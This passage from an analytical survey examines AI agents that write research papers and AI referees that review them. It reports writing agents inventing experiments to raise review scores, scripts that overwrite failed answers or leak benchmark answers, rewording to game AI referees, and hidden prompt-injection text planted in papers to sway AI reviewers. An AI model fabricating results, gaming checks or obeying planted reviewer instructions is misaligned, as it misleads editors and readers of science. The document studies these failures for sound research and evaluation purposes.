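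The developers then compared papers from a newer version with the code and result files. They found no invented references and no methods that had improperly used the test data. But they found descriptions of auxiliary experiments that the system had never run, although they had explicitly told the writing agent not to include any. Because these were secondary analyses, even a careful human reader might not think to doubt them.

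Refereeing sometimes made this worse. During development, the writing agent revised its drafts in response to an AI reviewer. When the reviewer complained about too few ablation studies, the agent often made some up, and the score rose. An honest agent with no time for more experiments would have kept the lower score, so a higher score in this process was, if anything, a reason to trust the paper less. In the final scoring, an AI referee gave 6.25 and 6.50 to two drafts extending one of the papers, but the developers chose a draft that had scored 6 because the higher-scoring ones contained more invented numbers and claims.

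Giving the writing agent a well-organised summary of the real results reduced its fabrications more than forbidding them did. Some still appeared, and the developers concluded that a person still has to check for them.

Some false results also start in the code. One task was to separate images of familiar kinds from those of unfamiliar kinds. The standard test program feeds in the two groups in separate batches. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image using statistics from the rest of its batch, and those statistics reflected which group the batch came from. The scores improved for a reason unrelated to recognising images. An expert who reads the code will see the problem at once, but a referee with only the manuscript has just the method, an explanation and the better score to go on.

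### The alphaXiv agent society

A much larger trial, in which referees sometimes had access to the code, appeared in November 2026. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) dates it to November 19 and lists it beside MoltJournal, a preprint server where agents earn the right to publish by reviewing. The rest of this discussion follows the fuller account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026).

For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies. Most were experiments on small language models, and anyone could rerun these experiments. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

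In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. This is encouraging because a correction depends on a claim being wrong. It is weaker evidence than it could be, though, because nobody knows how many wrong claims went uncorrected. The agents also had less reason than most human researchers to hide a disappointing result. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

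Some agents audited the literature by recomputing headline findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This shows that the tested claims matched the files, but not that the results in the files supported the papers' conclusions. If a script replaces wrong answers with right ones before saving, the audit will recompute the same inflated score from the altered file.

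#### The Journal of Agent Research

One laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research in the final week. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or just under four cents each. Then its credit ran out for a while and the referees stopped. The agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes had found a serious gap between code and claim in every one:

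- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

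Three submissions are too few to give a rate. But the editor's objections depended on what the programs did, so a better-written paper would not have prevented them. The withdrawal also shows criticism changing the record, which takes many human journals months or years.

The journal's ordinary referees saw only text. Maier reports a test in which they reviewed 16 flawed drafts and corrected versions of those drafts. The test measured how often they raised the objection that the flaw warranted.

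| | Objection raised | No objection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 flawed drafts | 11 | 5 |
| 16 corrected drafts | 10 | 6 |

Catching 11 flaws out of 16 looks respectable until one reads the second row. From these counts, the likelihood ratio of an objection is:

(11/16) / (10/16) = 1.1

A reader who thought a draft equally likely to be flawed or corrected should raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 52% on seeing the objection, and lower it to 45% if the referees raise no objection. The sample is small, and a rough calculation that treats the drafts as independent puts the true likelihood ratio between about 0.7 and 1.8. Even at 1.8, a referee's main objection would be only weak evidence of a flaw.

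The referees had some excuse, because the corrected drafts still disclosed the limitation, so a referee who raised it was pointing to a real weakness. But the referees could not tell a paper that hid a weakness from one that admitted it, as the journal's own editor observed. This is a serious failing, because an author who admits a limitation gets the same objection as one who conceals it, and an agent that learns from its reviews may conclude that admitting limitations has no benefit.

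#### Running the criticisms

A guest editor turned each of 276 referee criticisms into a script, which it ran on the data that the authors had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion of the paper they addressed, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

Before anyone ran a script, the label "major" was weak evidence that a criticism was fatal. Referees had applied it to 77 of the 101 criticisms that turned out to be fatal (76%) and to 79 of the 175 that did not (45%), so it was 1.7 times as common among the fatal ones. Half of the major criticisms overturned nothing, so an editor would often have been wrong to reject papers because of them, and about as often wrong to ignore them. The scripts tested each criticism against the data and showed whether it damaged the conclusion, so readers no longer had to guess from the label.

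These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.1, which measures something different. The 77 criticisms may include several of the same paper, and an agent wrote the scripts, which can contain mistakes. The figures also don't show how many fatal flaws the referees didn't mention. Still, this kind of text-only referee was quite good at suggesting what to test, though it was nearly useless as a judge. Reviews cost four cents each, so a venue can afford many suggestions if it has the computing power to follow them up.

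#### Results the agents misread

Checks of this kind work on numbers and code, but the agents were much weaker at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented a statistically non-significant finding as proof that there was no effect. A non-significant result means only that chance could explain the data. Suppose an experiment would detect a real effect half the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. A null result is then 1.9 times as likely (0.95/0.5) if there is no effect as if there is one. Someone who was 50% confident that there was no effect should then be only 66% confident.

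This makes the society's openness to negative results somewhat less valuable. If agents publish null results freely but describe them as proofs of absence, the archive accumulates a different kind of false claim. Rerunning the code won't expose these claims, because the number is right and only the description is wrong. A referee who reads the text can help, and the journal did flag overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Those flags may be accurate, but they are too common to do much to distinguish one paper from another.

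Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors from a server that was limiting their requests and presented the graph as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

#### Agent papers against human papers

The study compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts, with the authors' names removed, on a 10-point scale. Agent papers scored 2.08 points higher on how well their claims fitted the evidence, 2.01 higher on experimental rigour and 1.27 higher on reproducibility. Human papers scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

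There are good reasons to discount these ratings. The raters saw only text, and Maier reports that all 21 text-only AI judges tested elsewhere in the study failed a simple check on text with scrambled words. The agents' biggest lead was also for careful claims, even though most null results in their society came with an overclaim. Perhaps the human preprints overclaimed even more, or perhaps the raters were responding to cautious wording, which language models produce easily.

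A second comparison relied less on general impressions. The agents wrote most often about continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The study compared 125 agent papers on this topic with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026.

| | Human papers | Agent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 90% | 20% |
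| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agent papers diagnosed a problem in a test setting that the agents had built themselves and stopped there. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human papers had already been accepted by conferences that favour new methods and winning results. A fairer comparison would have included rejected human papers. But the selection effect would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 90% and 20%, and Wechsler made the same complaint about Agents4Science a year earlier. Checking code doesn't address this problem, because a venue could make sure every number in its archive was right and still publish very little that anyone needed to know.

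### Station

In most venues a bad acceptance misleads whoever reads the paper, but in Station it can also shape the research that follows. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes a virtual world of "rooms" where a handful of agents run experiments, write to each other and publish. Time passes in ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick. Agents leave after a few hundred ticks at most and new ones replace them, so much of what the community knows has to be written down to survive.

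The Archive Room is the formal record. A reviewer agent that takes no part in the research scores submissions one at a time on whether they contain extensive experiments, avoid overgeneralising and add something to the papers already there. Only papers it accepts enter the archive, where they stay permanently. When progress stalls, the system prompts all the agents to read the archive for ideas.

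The reviewer works from the submission, so its verdict depends on how thorough a paper looks. Chung and Du mention agents that could not get a paper accepted because of trivial formatting errors, which have no bearing on whether its findings are true. The reviewer's flaws mattered less in their first experiments because each research task had an outside evaluator. One task was to fit 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Agents submit the positions and sizes, and a program checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii, so the score doesn't depend on how well a paper is written. The agents reached 2.93957, compared with 2.93794 for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system.

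The archive contributed to the record but did not certify it. An agent named Praxis IV read an archived paper by another line of agents, reproduced its optimisation method and combined it with a search procedure from a third line. If the archived method had been worthless, the evaluator would have shown it within a few ticks. An archive with a weak referee can be useful when readers can test what they take from it in this way.

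#### Without a task or a referee

Chung and Du also ran a version called Open Station, with no research task and no reviewer. Its five agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, noticed that the same action used different amounts of their text-processing budget at different times. This happened because each agent's input included public messages from other agents, and some ticks had more messages than others. The agents instead concluded that they had discovered the Station's metabolism, and later that the Station was alive.

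The agents then developed rituals to respect it, which allowed only one agent at a time to do anything substantial. The cost spikes shrank as predicted, and the agents took this as confirmation that the Station was alive. But fewer active agents meant fewer messages, so the spikes would have shrunk either way, and the experiment didn't test the agents' belief.

Chung and Du blame the lack of any outside signal that could have contradicted the idea, and the models' agreeableness, since no agent ever seriously disputed it. Two more runs also drifted towards theories of consciousness. Open Station removed both the task and the reviewer, so we can't tell from it whether a reviewer alone would have stopped the drift. Using models from four companies did not stop it.

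#### Open-ended research

Most research has some purpose but no clear score. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave an extended version of Station the research questions from three ICLR papers but withheld the answers. Agents could run experiments but had no score and no internet access. They kept the reviewer, with instructions modelled on those for NeurIPS workshops. Du and Chung also added a supervisor agent that made the others stick to a research direction, and regular sessions in which agents criticised their own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert.

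Before the runs, the researchers had divided each paper's main findings into ten to twelve parts. Station's final reports recovered 62.7% of these on average. Two other research systems given the same questions and at least as much experiment time recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. An AI grader scored the reports. An author of one of the original papers marked a sample without knowing which system had written what, and agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

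This is a good test because the standard was external and the agents could not influence it. The original papers may have been in the models' training data, but prompting the models directly for the answers did not recover most of the findings. The larger limitation is that the score counts only recovered findings, so a report that recovered eight of eleven and added thirty false ones would score the same as a report with the eight alone. The result shows that agents in Station can find true things, but it is little evidence of how far to trust any particular paper in its archive. Du and Chung did not test a version without the archive's reviewer, so the reviewer's contribution is unknown.

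They had evidently seen the reviewer fail, because one of the self-criticism prompts warns agents against "publishing trivial or flawed papers in order to appear productive". An author of one of the ICLR papers rated 24 proposals by the agents that went beyond that paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for focusing on minor details.

The most useful evidence comes from claims that Du and Chung tested again after the runs. On a task about models that misdescribe images, agents found that halving the output of certain components in a model's last two layers raised its score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. On 1,000 new examples, the same change to the same model raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models also improved, one of them by more than 12 points, so the effect was real, but the original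 result greatly overstated its size on the first model.

Another task concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. The agents reported that the trait transferred best when the add-on trained into the second model was medium-sized, and weakly when it was large. A human team independently reported the same pattern at about the same time. Later work by Lawrence Feng, which Du and Chung cite, found that the pattern disappears with enough training data and a learning rate tuned to each size. The two results had seemed to confirm each other strongly, but both were true only of particular training settings. Internet access was switched off in Station, so the agents there could not have learned this from Feng's work, and the archive's reviewer could not have learned it from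 the agents' paper.

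## AI reviewers: accuracy, manipulation and shared errors

At Agents4Science and the Journal of Agent Research, AI referees that read only the manuscript wrote useful criticisms but gave unreliable verdicts. Researchers have tested other AI reviewers on a much larger scale, and some now write reviews that authors and editors prefer to human ones. A venue that relies on AI reviewers also needs their verdicts to depend on whether a paper is sound, even when its authors know that a language model will read it. If the venue uses several AI referees, its organizers need to know how much the additional reviews add.

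### How an AI review works

In the simplest design, a language model receives a manuscript and a prompt, then returns comments and a score in one pass. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built a more elaborate system for AAAI-26, a major artificial-intelligence conference, and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

The model receives each paper as a PDF and a text file, with instructions on when to rely on which. It looks for weaknesses in the paper's problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance, in that order, using its notes from earlier stages at each new one. It can run short Python programs to test formulas and search the web for related work. It then drafts a review from its notes, checks the draft for unsupported claims and contradictions with the paper, and revises it. The model does not receive the authors' data or experiment code, so it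 still reviews only the text, though it can check some of that text by calculation.

The AAAI-26 reviews contained no score or recommendation, because human committees made the decisions. A venue without such a committee needs scores and a rule for combining them. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a typical panel for their experiments in *BadScientist*. Three OpenAI models each score a paper, and a program compares the average score with a cutoff. The researchers used 200 papers from ICLR 2025 to set two alternative cutoffs. The first makes the panel accept the same share of those papers as the conference did. The second is the lowest score above which human referees had accepted at least half of the papers.

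Both methods fit the cutoff to human decisions rather than to which papers turned out to be right, and both assume future submissions will resemble past ones. A cutoff fitted to papers by human researchers may mean something quite different once agents write most submissions.

### Reviews that people prefer

All 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26 received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce in total and cost under a dollar per paper. Authors and committee members then rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2, and the AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated them more prone to overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving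 unhelpful suggestions.

The survey drew 5,834 responses, of which about 2,000 concerned AI reviews. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews were AI-generated, so enthusiasts or opponents may have answered more often. Among the committee members who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% reported that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

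Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They took published papers, had a language model insert one weakness into each, and counted how often the review identified it.

| Planted weakness | Single prompt | Full AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
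| All 783 altered papers | 43% | 64% |

The staged procedure clearly helps, and three-quarters is a good detection rate for errors of correctness. But the test used only altered papers, so it didn't measure how often the system would have raised the same objections to the originals. At the Journal of Agent Research, that comparison showed that a respectable detection rate was almost no evidence. The procedure also lost some findings between stages. The significance stage caught 53% of the planted weaknesses in significance, but only 45% appeared in the final review.

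The comparison with human referees most favourable to AI appeared in October 2026. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good, with 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rating theirs high or very high in quality.

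Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the first, it had only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. In the second, it had a purpose-built prompt and web search, which it used about twelve times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews of each paper, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did better on every measure. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

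An AI judge might prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors' judgements are a further safeguard. Their result is stronger than what others have found. They cite two other comparisons. In one, of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

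Neither the Harvard study nor the AAAI-26 pilot measured whether accepted papers are more likely to be correct than rejected ones. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 made no recommendation, and rapidPeer told its reviewers to help the author revise the paper, not to focus on whether it met a particular standard. Twenty accurate criticisms can help an author improve a paper, but an editor who has to accept or reject it needs to know whether any of them is fatal. Excessive attention to minor issues was among the main complaints at AAAI-26.

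### From a good review to a reliable verdict

AI verdicts depend heavily on which model gives them. In the preprint *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 032*, four language models reviewed 200 papers published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The most lenient model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and the strictest did so for all of them. When the researchers planted one flaw in each paper, detection rates ranged from 17% to 60.5%. A model that objects to every paper in *Nature* would presumably object to every weaker paper too, so its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about a paper's quality.

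A venue can correct for strict reviewers by adjusting its cutoff if their scores rank papers in roughly the right order. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested this ranking on submissions to ICLR 2026. A classifier had labelled 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as AI-generated, and 8,015 papers had at least one AI review and one human review. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

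This comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores varies less than a single score. The committee also used the human scores to make the decisions being predicted, although it used the AI-generated scores too. Even so, 71% is well above chance, so the AI scores contain some information about what a committee will accept.

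In finance, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores for papers presented at two 2024 meetings with their later publication records. A one-standard-deviation increase in score was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The model's ratings of correctness and exposition accounted for this association, and its ratings of originality and significance added nothing. Publication also depends on referees' opinions, but the model could not have seen those opinions.

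The gap between models and human reviewers may be closing. The Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI safety research, mentions preliminary data from the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of papers. On roughly 33 to 45 papers, the strongest models' ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other. The uncertainty is wide, and agreement between humans is a low bar. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

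Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance more directly in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They gave 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025 to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a publicly available AI referee that reads only the manuscript. The tool gives scores and comments but no decision, so the researchers read each review and labelled whether it favoured acceptance. By their labels, it favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A reader who thought a paper had a 32% chance of being good enough for ICLR should raise that estimate to 41% after a favourable review. The ratio is close to the 1.6 for Lu and colleagues' Automated Reviewer, and both were measured on papers whose authors were not trying to fool the referee.

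### Papers written to fool a machine

Jiang and colleagues tested the extreme case with a GPT-5 agent that did no experiments. It invented results, graphed them and wrote a complete manuscript. Its strategies were to claim extraordinary improvements, compare its method only with weak rivals, add precise-looking statistics, polish the cross-references and captions, or include a proof with a hidden gap. The three-model panel accepted up to 82% of these papers, depending on the strategy. Even a panel that accepted every genuine paper would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2 against fabrications that used the most successful strategy.

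The referees often raised concerns about integrity in their comments but still gave the same paper a score high enough for acceptance. A human editor who read the comments might have stopped the paper, but a program that averages scores uses only the numbers. Instructing the referees to look for fabrication helped little, and their detection accuracy was barely better than chance.

These referees were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, and current ones would probably catch more of the clumsy cases. A venue could also fix part of the problem by letting a serious integrity concern block acceptance until someone resolves it. That would work only if such concerns were rare for honest papers, and the near-chance detection suggests that they were not rare with these models.

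Rewording a genuine paper also raises its score. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source files and an AI review, and asked for a rewrite in a single prompt. The science stayed the same, but AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. They call this *paper laundering*. It needs no technical skill and breaks no conference rule, because most venues allow authors to use AI to improve their writing. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rephrased only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. When the original AI verdict was "reject", the program inflated the evaluation more than half the time.

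Clear writing deserves some credit, and human referees reward it too, but a better abstract does not strengthen an experiment's evidence. If many papers score near a venue's cutoff, a half-point gain from better writing will get a good number of them accepted.

Some authors try to influence AI reviewers through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a document that a language model will treat as an instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 arXiv preprints with concealed instructions, often in white or microscopic type, asking AI reviewers for favourable assessments. By November 2026 the practice had reached published papers. Torres notes a Retraction Watch report on the researcher Nick Brown, who found such instructions hidden inside figures. These are harder to find because a program that scans a PDF's text for suspicious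 phrases will miss words that are part of an image. Current models remained susceptible to prompt injection in the controlled tests of *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

This kind of manipulation also threatens human-run venues, because many of their referees quietly use AI. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, used watermarked PDFs to catch referees who used language models after agreeing not to. Baumann and colleagues report that it flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. Instructions hidden in a manuscript might therefore reach a language model even where the rules forbid using one. AI-run venues are easier targets because the author can be certain that a model will read the manuscript.

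### Optimising against the referee

Authors can make an AI referee less reliable without intending to deceive it. *Review Arcade* (2026) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI reviewer's score may reflect quality fairly well when authors write for human readers, but if they revise until the score is high, it increasingly reflects their efforts to raise it.

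Even random variation is enough to produce this effect. Take the venue from the earlier example, which accepts 60% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that authors can run the same AI referee privately, lightly reword the paper after each rejection, and submit when it passes. If each attempt is independent, then after five attempts

- a sound paper has passed at least once with probability 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%, and
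- an unsound paper has passed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The ratio has fallen to about 1.5, although the referee is as good as before. Human referees are vulnerable to repeated submission too, but each attempt takes the author months, while five AI reviews cost a few dollars. A venue that wants its verdicts to keep their value therefore has to either keep the exact referee private or limit attempts and count all of them.

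*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that starts from a published machine-learning paper, looks for a better method, runs the experiments and writes a new paper. The system then sends the draft to an AI referee called ScholarPeer. If ScholarPeer scores the draft below 8 out of 10, the system plans and runs further experiments to address the criticism, revises the draft and resubmits it. The team also scored the drafts with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in the revisions.

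| 49 papers | ScholarPeer score | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford score | Stanford accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.2 | 23 | 5.6 | 24 |
| After one round | 6.9 | 39 | 5.8 | 36 |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 46 | 5.7 | 34 |

The first round probably improved the papers somewhat, since the outside referee also accepted twelve more of them. The new experiments could explain that, although both referees may also score the same kind of response to criticism highly. In the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the outside referee accepted two fewer. A drop of two is too small to mean anything by itself, but there is no sign that ScholarPeer's extra acceptances reflected anything the outside referee could detect. Over both rounds, the score from ScholarPeer, which was the one trained against, rose by 2.4 points, while the outside referee's rose by 0.1.

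ScientistTwo has to run experiments to answer its referee, but Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent sometimes made them up, and that system's scores also rose.

### High machine scores and human rejections

ScientistTwo produced papers for 86 of its 107 problems. ScholarPeer accepted 92% of these papers, and the Stanford reviewer accepted 72%. The Stanford reviewer also accepted 76% of a set of human-written NeurIPS 2025 papers that ScientistTwo had used as starting points. Nam and colleagues conclude that their system writes papers that meet the acceptance threshold of leading conferences.

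The 72% is less impressive given that, by Zhang and colleagues' figures, the same reviewer favoured 76% of accepted ICLR papers but also 52% of rejected ones. Its average scores were 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, against 5.7 for ScientistTwo. Because it separates accepted human papers from rejected ones by only a quarter of a point, its scores cannot show with any confidence that a new kind of author has reached the standard. The two teams may also have turned its reviews into decisions differently. Nam and colleagues also reran the code behind the papers, which is a better test of whether the papers' reported results are real.

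Human experts reached a very different verdict on two other agent-written papers in the summer of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

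The contrast does not prove that the machine scores were wrong. ScientistTwo also used Opus 4.8, along with a Gemini model, but in a different system. It had a published method to improve and benchmarks to measure the improvement, while the agents in the case studies had an open question and no score to raise. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the graders, who had spent months on their own approach to the same question, knew that an AI had written them.

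The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and in dozens of rounds their reviewing process never returned an acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The reviews were right about these papers, but the agents failed to act on them properly and mostly added caveats and carried on. These papers were openly weak, however, so they were an easier test of AI reviewers than papers whose weaknesses do not appear in the text.

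### What changes when the referee opens the files

Zhang and colleagues ran that test on a larger scale. In a setup called ResearchArena, they had three commercial coding agents choose topics, run experiments and write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. The Stanford reviewer scored the manuscripts. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and result files. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files.

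| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When papers were scored on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's matched the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. They also scored half a point higher than Codex's, although they contradicted their own files about six times as often. That lead almost disappeared when the scoring also considered the files. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

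Some of the drop in scores may come from the change of referee, because the artifact reviews used different models and instructions from the Stanford tool. Having the same referees score each paper with and without its files would show how much. But the human inspection does not depend on either set of scores, and it found mismatches that a reader of the manuscript could not detect.

Papers whose experiments needed a graphics processor show the same pattern. For both Codex and Kimi Code, the manuscript-only reviewer scored these papers higher than the rest, while the artifact reviewers scored them lower, by a trivial amount for Codex and by half a point for Kimi Code. These experiments crash or run out of memory more often, but the papers tend to have more polished prose and more figures.

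The AI referees were still less strict than people when they opened the files. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of AI review credited agents for reporting negative results honestly, which human referees would not have counted as a strength. Artifact review gives a referee better evidence, but the referee can still weigh it badly.

### How many opinions ten referees provide

A common remedy for an unreliable referee is to ask several, which works well when their errors are independent because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on their panel's chance of a wrong decision that falls exponentially with the number of referees, assuming independent errors. In the worst case, however, the panel accepted most of the fabricated papers.

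Suppose that *n* referees have equally large errors, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

A panel of independent referees with the same variance would have

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

members. This is the *effective number* of referees. Ten referees with *r* = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or 1.8.

| Referees | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
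|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However many referees a venue adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At *r* = 0.5, a hundred referees are worth no more than two independent ones. This limit accounts only for errors that vary from paper to paper. If every referee scores agent-written papers a point too high, their average will also be a point too high.

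Referees' scores can correlate because the referees are right, so the correlation between scores can't be used as *r*. Think of each score as the paper's quality plus an error. If quality and error vary equally across papers, and the errors are independent, two referees' scores will have a correlation of 0.5, and ten such referees count as ten. If the scores have nothing to do with quality and the errors correlate at 0.5, the scores will also correlate at 0.5, but ten referees count as 1.8. The correlation of 0.48 that Bianchi and colleagues found at Agents4Science is consistent with either case.

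Baumann and colleagues had AI referees score 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. In the NeurIPS experiments that Kirgis and colleagues cite, about half of the variation in human scores was subjective. If the same holds at ICLR, a human score correlates at about √0.5, or 0.71, with the judgment that human referees share about a paper. An AI score then correlates with that shared judgment at about 0.15/0.71, or 0.21, so the shared judgment accounts for about 0.21² ≈ 0.04 of the 0.49 correlation between AI scores.

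On these rough figures, more than nine-tenths of the agreement between AI referees comes from something other than quality as human referees see it. If all of that is error, ten AI referees are worth about two independent ones. Sixty papers are too few for precise estimates, and a true human correlation of 0.3 would raise the shared-quality part to 0.18. Some of the rest may also be real quality, such as technical correctness, that tired human referees overlook. Separating real quality from error requires papers whose soundness is independently known.

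The wording of the reviews also suggests that AI reviewers share habits. Baumann and colleagues found that two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when written by AI and 0.81 when written by humans, where 1 means identical. One referee running on Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A second review that asks the same questions adds little, though similar wording does not show that the judgements are wrong.

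### Shared errors across models

Shared errors can be measured more cleanly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

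Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human students would also converge on them. Errors in the answer key would also raise agreement, since good models would choose the same correct answer that the key marks wrong. The 60% is not a value of *r*, so it cannot go into the formula above, but it does show that models from different developers are far from independent.

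Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A venue that appointed both as reviewers would get little more than one independent opinion.

More accurate models share more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the first dataset, two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It starts from the observation that two good models agree often just because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will still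 be right on 81% of questions. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

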